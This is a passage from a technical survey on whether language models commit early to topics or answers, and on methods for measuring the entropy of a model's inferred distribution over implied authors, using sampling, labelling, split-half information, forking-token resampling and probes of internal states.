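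A further experiment looked for signs of a planned topic by supplying the first words of the reply. The words "Haggis is", for example, followed either the open request about food or a request to describe haggis. G. and Lindsey then sampled ten continuations and averaged the next-word entropy over most of the first 300 tokens. In the post-trained model, entropy was higher after the open request in all eight domains, as one would expect if the opening conflicted with a plan to write about something else. The base model showed the reverse pattern. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction for the post-trained model, but its abstract and chart agree on this one.)

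Surprise could explain at least part of this result without a stored plan. In another experiment, G. and Lindsey added a single word to a text and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Words that were more surprising than expected, measured by log loss, raised entropy in both base and post-trained models, and the effect was similar in size. After a word that was exactly as surprising as expected, entropy fell sharply in chats but barely changed elsewhere. Changing the model's internal representation of surprise also changed its entropy. An opening about haggis is surprising to a model that usually writes about pizza, whether or not it had stored "pizza" anywhere.

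The most direct evidence for a stored plan comes from changing the internal values that a model stores as it reads. A transformer keeps a set of these values for each token and uses them in later computations. G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that researchers might have written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to answer a question and then report whether this had happened. Before the model reported, G. and Lindsey replaced the stored values for the question with those from a different question.

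In one version, the model had freely answered the open request about food and would have correctly reported that nobody had written its opening. The replacement values came from the request to describe haggis. The swap made the model report a prewritten opening in all eight domains for at least one timing, and in five when the swap happened at the first generated token.

In the other version, the researchers had written the opening of the answer themselves. In the five domains where the model reliably noticed this, it gave the correct verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. When the researchers swapped in the values for the matching specific question, that probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even when they made it after the model had finished its answer. The part of the change that lay along the model's representations of surprise and entropy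 had no effect on the verdict, so the verdict depends on different information from the entropy effect.

G. and Lindsey interpret the stored values as the model's intended topic. But the specific question named haggis, so the swap changed what the question appeared to ask. An answer about pizza does not fit a request to describe haggis, and a model could detect that mismatch without a stored plan. A stricter test would swap values between two requests that name no food but lead the model to name different favourites. If the verdict still changed, the stored values would have to contain more than the question's wording.

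### Answers that stabilise before they appear

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured commitment from the model's own probabilities. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, in a five-line reply that ended with a verdict. At every token before the verdict, the researchers calculated how likely the model was to continue with each answer:

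δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

They counted the model as committed from the first point at which δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2, provided that δ never changed sign afterwards. With natural logarithms, a difference of 2 gives one answer 88% of the two answers' combined probability. Rerunning the model from each point would have added no information, because the experiment used a temperature of 0, at which a rerun always reproduces the rest of the reply.

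In three versions of this task, the answer stabilised on average 17 to 20 tokens before it appeared. In a fourth task, which asked whether one sum was larger than another, it stabilised 31 tokens before. The verdict in that task appeared at about token 37, so the answer had typically stabilised within about the first six tokens. In a stricter version of the experiment, the answer still stabilised before it appeared, but by fewer tokens.

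The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. The model was right in only 84% of the comparisons, and in eight cases it settled on a wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before stating it. A strong standing bias towards one answer could lengthen the average lead, because replies that ended with that answer would count as settled from the start. In the longer replies, earlier lines may also have contained enough of the calculation to make the answer obvious.

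Zhang and colleagues trained a linear readout to recover δ from the network's internal state. Its predictions correlated with δ at 0.93 to 0.96 when tested on the same version of the task, but at about 0.4 on a reworded prompt left out of training. Altering the internal state moved δ slightly but did not reliably change the final answer. The experiment therefore shows an early preference in the model's probabilities, but does not show a stored decision that controls what the model writes.

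### Plans, secrets and unstated authors

These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of commitment. A narrow output distribution means only that repeated samples tend to agree. A stored plan is an internal state that favours one outcome before the text reveals it and influences the later words. A secret held across turns must also persist through new messages that would fit other choices equally well. Gemini 3 chose "GALAXY" within one turn and lost it before the next, so a failure at hangman does not rule out planning within a single reply.

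G. and Lindsey demonstrated a narrow distribution for topics and found suggestive evidence of stored plans for them. Zhang and colleagues showed that yes-or-no answers can stabilise early. Baldelli and colleagues showed that models can keep words and illnesses secret across turns if they have private memory. None of these experiments tested whether a model settles on an unstated author. The experiment with pirates and scientists comes closest, but its prompt named those characters, and it measured entropy while the models read finished answers.

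The results for answers may not apply to authors. A model can calculate the answer to a sum from the prompt, but an underspecified prompt has no correct author, so an early preference for one would have to come from the model's prior or from weak clues in the wording.

An author also differs from a secret word by leaving traces throughout a text. A journalist's first paragraph already gives evidence of who wrote it, whereas the blanks in a hangman game can still fit many words after several turns. A model can therefore keep a consistent voice by inferring the author again at every word, without storing a choice, so its failure at hangman does not imply that its characters will be unstable.

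Facts about an author that the text has not yet stated are more like the secret word. Kang and colleagues noted that separate runs from one short description can give the same speaker different hometowns. A researcher could apply the regeneration test by letting a model write several paragraphs in one voice, adding "I grew up in", and sampling the next words many times. Different hometowns would show that the model had not fixed this detail, even if the voice was steady. If the same town came up every time, the model might have stored it earlier, or it might work out the same default each time it needs one, like the hangman player who always uses "planet".

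## How to measure the entropy of a model's author posterior

The entropy of an author posterior is defined only relative to a list of possible authors. In this section, an author is a type of writer, such as a student, journalist, advertiser or hobbyist. The quantity to measure is H(author | prompt), the entropy of the model's probability distribution over these types given the prompt.

No published study appears to have directly measured the entropy of a large language model's author posterior. Kang and colleagues expect a broad mixture of speakers from base models, but they measured the messages rather than the speakers. The methods below come from research on related problems.

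The list should cover every continuation, if necessary with a type called "other", and its types should not overlap. A finer list gives a higher figure:

H(fine list) = H(coarse list) + sum over types of p(type) × H(subtypes within that type)

If journalists have a weight of 0.25 and half of them cover sport, listing sports journalists separately adds 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 bits. Two entropies are therefore comparable only if they use the same list of authors. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely authors that would produce the same entropy.

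An ideal predictor has a single author posterior, which every sound method would recover. In a real model, the answer to a direct question about the author, the information in the internal state, and the sampled continuations may each imply a different posterior. The dispute over mixtures and default writers is about what models write, so sampled continuations are the best standard for judging the other methods.

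### Why the next word is not enough

The entropy of the next word is easy to read from a model, but only part of it concerns the author:

H(word | prompt) = I(author; word | prompt) + average of H(word | author, prompt)

The first term on the right is the mutual information between author and word, and the second is the variability of each author's own choices. In the newsletter example, the first word had an entropy of 0.99 bits, of which only 0.23 bits were information about the author. The entropy over authors was 1.49 bits.

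Even the complete next-word distribution does not determine the mixture. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeats a three-digit cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random digit. The latent variable is the current place in the cycle. The table shows what an ideal reader would believe and predict.

| Digits seen so far | Possible places in the cycle | Entropy over places | Next digit is 0 | Digit after that is 0 |
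|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Three, equally likely | 1.58 bits | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | Two, equally likely | 1 bit | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | One | 0 bits | 50% | 100% |

The next-digit forecast is the same in every row, although the reader is completely uncertain in the first row and completely certain in the last. The second digit distinguishes the rows. The martingale posterior uses whole generated sequences for the same reason, as Falck and colleagues point out using the example of a coin.

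For a whole continuation, there are two ways to write the information about the author:

I(author; text | prompt) = H(text | prompt) − average of H(text | author, prompt)

I(author; text | prompt) = H(author | prompt) − average of H(author | text, prompt)

The last term in the second line is the uncertainty about the author that remains after reading the text. It is never negative, so the information a text gives about its author is at most the author entropy, and the two are equal only if every text identifies its author. Short texts therefore give a lower bound on the author entropy. In the newsletter example, even ten sentence openings give only 0.99 of the 1.49 bits.

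One way is to calculate the first line directly. Averaging −log₂ p(text) over sampled continuations estimates H(text | prompt). The other term requires a model of each author, and *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) shows one way to build them. The study trained a separate small GPT-2 network on each of eight authors' works. Every network had its lowest loss on new text by its own author, so comparing losses identified all eight correctly. Networks trained only on function words, or only on content words, also learned each author's habits, though less well.

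But the calculation subtracts one large number from another. A continuation of 200 tokens at 4 bits each has an entropy of 800 bits, while the entropy over four types of author is at most 2 bits. A 1% error in either term is about 8 bits, four times the largest possible answer. An author model's loss is also at least as high as the true entropy of that author's text, which makes the estimated information too low. For long texts, using the second line and estimating the author of each text is more practical.

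### Sampling continuations and labelling them

The simplest procedure is to sample many continuations of the prompt, assign each one to a type of author, and compute the entropy of the distribution over types. A person, a trained classifier or another language model can assign the types. The procedure assumes that each continuation has one implied author and is long enough to reveal who that is.

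A labeller should give a probability for every type instead of a single guess. Suppose that a model's author weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but its continuations are too short to reveal anything about the author. If a labeller is given these weights and always picks the most likely type, it assigns every text to the first, and the measured entropy is 0 bits. If it gives all three probabilities for each text, their average has the correct entropy of 1.5 bits. But if its prior treats the three types as equally common, the measured entropy is 1.58 bits. When the texts are uninformative, the result depends on the labeller's prior and not on the model's posterior.

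Probabilistic labels also show when the texts contain too little evidence about their authors. The entropy of the averaged probabilities estimates H(author | prompt), while the average entropy of the individual labels estimates the uncertainty that remains after reading a text. If the second figure is nearly as large as the first, the researcher needs longer texts.

Language models can now label some kinds of author very accurately. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct developer for 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, accuracy was at most 35%. The models doing the labelling usually mistook Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude.

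Accuracy on human authors also depended on familiarity. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known, 20% of those by authors it rated as moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by authors it rated as unknown. Mistaking obscure authors for familiar ones makes the measured entropy too low. Broad types such as student or advertiser may be easier to recognise than individuals, but a researcher would have to measure the error rates for each list.

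The labeller also has to be asked to identify the implied author, the person the text suggests. A language model wrote every continuation in the sample, so a good detector asked who wrote each one could answer "an AI" every time, giving an entropy of 0 bits.

Grouping continuations by the person they portray may be difficult when the model's own habits are stronger than the character's. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network in which five different models played a range of personas. Vocabulary features identified the underlying model with 92% accuracy but the persona with 33%, which was still 14 times chance. A labeller that relies on vocabulary could therefore group a model's continuations together even if they portray different people.

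### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher samples 200 continuations of a short opening, and a labeller assigns them to four types.

| Author type | Continuations | Share | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 110 | 0.55 | 0.47 bits |
| Journalist | 50 | 0.25 | 0.50 bits |
| Advertiser | 30 | 0.15 | 0.41 bits |
| Hobbyist | 10 | 0.05 | 0.22 bits |
| Total | 200 | 1.00 | 1.60 bits |

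An entropy of 1.60 bits corresponds to about three equally likely writers. The standard error for a sample of this size is about 0.07 bits, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 1.47 to 1.73 bits.

Small samples also miss rare authors, which lowers the estimate. With four types and 200 texts, this bias is only about 0.01 bits. It becomes severe when the list is long, because 200 texts can show at most 200 types, which limits the estimate to 7.6 bits. A model that spread its weight evenly over the million combinations of twenty two-valued traits would have about 20 bits of author entropy, so the estimate would be at least 12 bits too low.

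Labelling errors usually matter more. Suppose the model puts all its probability on one of four author types, and the labeller is wrong 20% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three. The labels will have shares of 0.8, 0.067, 0.067 and 0.067. Their entropy is 1.04 bits, about the same as for two equally likely types, although the true entropy is zero.

A researcher who knows the error rate can correct for it. Each observed share combines correct labels with mistakes from the other types:

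observed share = 0.8 × true share + 0.067 × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the shares in the table gives 0.66 for students, 0.25 for journalists, 0.11 for advertisers and −0.02 for hobbyists. The hobbyist share is negative because the labeller's mistakes alone would put about 13 texts in that group, but the group contains only 10, so the data contain no evidence of hobbyists. Setting their share to zero and rescaling the others gives an entropy of 1.26 bits, equivalent to about 2.4 equally likely writers.

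The same labels therefore give an entropy of 1.60 bits if the labeller is perfect and 1.26 bits if it makes these errors. If the errors are uneven, like those Desai and colleagues found, the correction requires a table of how often the labeller mistakes each type for each other type. Texts by known authors can supply that table.

### Asking the model to name the author

Another method takes less compute because it runs the model only once per prompt. The researcher adds "The writer of this text is a" after the prompt, as in the martingale test for prose, and rescales the model's probabilities for all the listed types to add up to 1.

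Rescaling can hide how little probability the model gives the listed types. If they together receive only 2%, the resulting entropy describes a small and possibly unusual part of the model's prediction. When the prompt lists the options, their order may also affect the answer, so it is safer to average over several orders.

The added phrase is itself evidence about the author. Suppose the weights for the coffee sentence are 0.25 for a journalist, 0.5 for a student and 0.25 for an advertiser. If journalists are ten times as likely as the others to state their occupation, an ideal predictor that reads the added phrase raises the journalist's weight to 0.77 and lowers the student's to 0.15 and the advertiser's to 0.08. The entropy falls from 1.5 bits at the prompt to 0.99 bits after the phrase.

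A model's answers may also fail to reflect what it has inferred. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions could tell AI-written German texts from human ones. Linear classifiers applied to the models' internal states separated the two well, as did simple counts of words and phrases. The models' answers did not separate them, and often assigned the human texts a higher probability of AI authorship. On average, post-training made the answers worse.

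The same study varied the stated proportion of AI texts. Under Bayes' rule, changing it should shift the log odds of each answer by the change in the prior log odds. Base models shifted their answers too little, and most post-trained models shifted theirs too much. Entropy calculated from these answers would be unreliable even if the models ranked the authors correctly.

A little training on labels can also change the answers sharply. Laubrock added 2,000 correct authorship judgements of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became inverted on chat messages. Label-based entropy may therefore change after post-training because the model answers questions about authors differently, even if the mixture it writes from stays the same.

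Newer models perform much better in the tests by Desai and colleagues, but the documents in those tests averaged 751 words. Laubrock cut the chat messages to 25 words, which is closer to an underspecified prompt. In a pilot with these messages, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own.

Some labels are also too broad to distinguish authors. G. found that a model assigned a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own summaries, and a similar probability to having written a base model's summaries. The label "me" apparently covered any text that the model could plausibly have produced.

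### Comparing two halves of a continuation

Another approach needs no list of authors. If a model draws on several writers, the first half of a continuation should help to predict the second, because both halves come from the same writer. Suppose that the author is the only thing connecting them. The first half can then provide information about the second only through what it reveals about the author, so the data-processing inequality gives

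I(first half; second half | prompt) ≤ I(first half; author | prompt) ≤ H(author | prompt)

The information that the halves share is then a lower bound on author entropy. To estimate it, a researcher can sample many continuations, split each one, and use the model to score every second half after its own first half and after all the others:

score = average of log₂ [ p(second half | own first half) / mean of p(second half | each first half) ]

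The mean in the denominator includes the text's own first half, so with 200 continuations the score cannot exceed log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. A score of 0 means knowing the right first half does not help.

The bound is weak if either half carries little information about the author. In the newsletter example, the first two sentence openings share only 0.06 bits, although the author entropy is 1.49 bits. Longer halves give a better bound, but they make it less plausible that the author is the only connection between them.

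Two halves of a story share characters, a setting and a subject, even if every story in the sample has the same implied author. A columnist who picks among eight subjects with equal probability would produce 3 bits of shared information between the halves, although the author entropy is 0. Repeated phrases and formatting also add shared information, so without further controls the total can exceed the author entropy.

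Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing only continuations on the same subject. If the halves are independent given both author and subject, the information they share within subjects is at most the author entropy that remains once the subject is known. On average, this remaining entropy is no higher than the original author entropy, so the result is again a lower bound. It can be too low because subject and author often go together. If only advertisers write about a certain roastery, holding the subject fixed removes the difference between advertisers and other writers.

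Another control is to interrupt the text with a new task that suits every author, such as describing the weather, and ask for the same writer's response. The original subject would then matter less, but style could still connect the two passages. This works only if the model still attributes both passages to one person.

### Resampling along a text

The methods so far measure entropy at one point in a text. Repeating the measurement at successive words shows when the text begins to rule out possible authors. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a procedure of this kind for answers to questions.

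GPT-3.5 first wrote a response by choosing the most likely token at each step. At each position, the researchers then substituted up to ten possible tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 completions for each token. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracted the final answer from every completion. The researchers weighted these answers by the tokens' probabilities to get the distribution of outcomes at that position.

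In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress. For the first 33 tokens, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome. At the next token the model wrote the name "Mia", and the distribution collapsed onto Mia Sara, a wrong answer. Bigelow and colleagues call such a token a forking token.

A statistical test detected at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses to a task about joining letters, in 7% of short stories that had to end in one of two given ways, and in no responses to the coin-flip tasks.

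The researchers also estimated how often sampling would avoid every token that led to a very different outcome. They counted an outcome as very different if the change was comparable to moving from even odds to about 92% for one of two outcomes. For the stories, the chance of avoiding all such tokens averaged 27%. Abrupt changes along the chosen path were rare, but many nearby paths led to a different ending.

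One could study authors by replacing the final answer with the label of the implied author and calculating the entropy at each position. A sharp fall in entropy would show that the preceding words had made one author much more likely. An ideal mixture also produces forks, since a word such as "ours" in the coffee example leaves only the advertiser as a possible author. A fork therefore does not show that the model lacks an author posterior.

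The original procedure would have to change in at least two ways. The starting texts should come from ordinary sampling, because picking the most likely token at each step need not produce text by the most likely author. The 5% threshold should be removed, because an open-ended prompt may have hundreds of possible next words, each with a probability below 5%.

The third change is to count every sample equally. The published formula gives more weight to completions with higher probability, but sampling already makes likely completions more common, so a plain count is safer for measuring authors. Suppose two writers are equally likely, and one always produces the same text while the other picks among ten texts with equal probability. They appear equally often in the samples, but weighting each sample by its probability gives the first writer a 91% share and lowers the measured entropy from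 1 bit to 0.44.

The main obstacle is the number of tokens required. The original procedure used about a million for each starting text, so the researchers analysed only 30 examples per task. Small samples of completions also limit precision. With the author shares in the worked example, 30 completions from one position would give a standard error of about 0.17 bits, which is too large to detect gradual changes.

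### Reading beliefs from the internal state

If a network represents its author posterior, it may be possible to calculate the entropy from its internal state without generating any text. Shai and colleagues developed the basic method with small transformers trained on hidden Markov models. For these sources, they could calculate the exact posterior over hidden states after any sequence of tokens, which they call the belief state. They then fitted a linear function, or probe, that predicts the belief state b from the network's activations a:

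b ≈ W × a + c

For a source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. The probe recovered this fractal from a two-dimensional part of the network's 64-dimensional internal state. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the texts, the fractal disappeared.

A second source produced two random digits and then a third that depended on whether the first two matched. This source has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that would matter only later in the text. It would have to do the same to distinguish between authors who are likely to use the same next word.

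For this source, the probe recovered the belief states only when it read all the layers together, rather than the last layer alone. Shai and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that the users represented in training data act like separate sources, so a model has to infer both the user and the user's current state.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the method to six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. At the best layer, probes recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Changing the part of the internal state that held the belief moved the models' predictions towards those implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not move them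 towards the same target.

These prompts provided far more evidence than an underspecified one. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, and Balcells and colleagues fitted their main probes only after token 15,000. They also caution that the probes may be detecting some other feature from which the belief follows. It remains unclear whether the information beyond what the next token requires affects later predictions.

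Ordinary prose is harder because no one knows the correct posterior. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, solved this by adding a known variable to generated text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program steered it, at every token, along one of eight directions in its internal state. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the program usually kept the same one but occasionally switched to a neighbour. Since Jerpelea knew how each direction changed the model's word probabilities, Bayes' rule gave the exact posterior over the eight directions at every token.

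A small network trained on these documents learned to track the hidden direction imperfectly. The probe had an R² of 0.49 and identified the current direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. A control network trained on text with a different switching pattern still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. A moderately successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the right prior.

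Imperfect probes also tend to overstate entropy, because linear regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. If four authors are equally common and every text identifies its author, the true entropy is 0. A probe with an R² of 0.5 would typically assign the right author a probability of about 0.625 and each of the others 0.125, which gives an entropy of 1.55 bits. A probe that found no information about the author would assign each one 0.25, which gives the maximum of 2 bits. A high measured entropy could therefore reflect a broad mixture or a poor probe.

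Language models may represent beliefs about authors nonlinearly. *The Shape of Beliefs* found curved representations of numerical distributions in base models. If representations of beliefs about authors are also curved, a straight line between the internal states for two writers may not pass through the states for mixtures of them.

Another option is to train a probe on texts labeled with their true authors. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers could predict personal attributes from part of a model's internal state, even for authors outside the classifiers' training data. But such a classifier's uncertainty can differ from the model's, because the classifier may combine clues that the model never uses in writing, or miss information that the model does use. A probe trained instead on the model's own answers, as in the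 story-rating study by Bigelow and colleagues, would reproduce any errors in those answers.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for beliefs in Gemma-2-9B without using labels and found 13 groups of features that seemed to represent mixtures of several states. Levinson then tested whether the features in each group predicted the next word better together than any one did alone, as a real mixture should. Five groups passed at least one version of the test, and the best-supported one concerned grammatical person. The two groups that described register, such as conversational or formal writing, are the closest to types of author, and both failed.

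### Checks on a measurement

Researchers should sample the continuations at temperature 1 without truncation. Top-p sampling can remove a rare author, as in the earlier example of a writer with a weight of 8%. A researcher can test for hidden truncation by comparing the average log loss of the sampled tokens with the average entropy of the model's full next-token distributions. The two should agree apart from sampling error, but the log loss will be lower if the program has removed unlikely tokens.

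Researchers can test the whole measurement by training small networks on corpora with known authors. One corpus could have four equally common authors, for a prior entropy of 2 bits. Another could give one author 97% of the texts and the other three 1% each, for an entropy of 0.24 bits. If a method can't distinguish the networks trained on these two corpora, it can't settle the dispute over default writers. A third corpus with a single author would show how much entropy comes from the labeller's errors alone.

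Jerpelea's design would suit this purpose if the hidden direction never switched within a document. The direction would then act as the author, and Bayes' rule would still give the exact posterior for any prompt. But the directions might not resemble human writers, so a labeller that worked on this corpus could still fail on ordinary prose.

Real texts with known authors are a useful supplement. *PersonalBench* (2026) selects 50 bloggers from a corpus of 19,320, each with at least 200 posts for training and 50 for testing. Equal numbers of posts from all 50 would give a prior entropy of 5.6 bits. But the raw first sentences of posts are poor substitutes for neutral prompts, because they can easily identify the author. When *PersonalBench* used them as prompts, a model with no other information about the bloggers still passed half of the same-author judgements.

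If a reference posterior is available, the comparison should include each author's weight as well as the entropy. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same entropy as weights of 0.1 and 0.9 (0.47 bits), so a method could get the entropy right with the weights swapped. A mismatch with the reference can come from the method or from the network, which may have learned the corpus imperfectly. If labelled continuations match the reference but a probe does not, the error is more likely to come from the probe than from the network.

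Finally, the researcher can label the first 50, 100 and 200 words of each continuation. Individual labels should become more certain as the text lengthens, but for an ideal mixture the average probability of each author type stays the same. If the average probability of the student type rises from 0.5 at 50 words to 0.7 at 200, the labeller may be misjudging short texts, or the model's writing may be drifting towards one voice. To help distinguish these explanations, the researcher can cut texts by known authors to the same lengths and label them too. Any change in the averages for those texts must come from the labeller.
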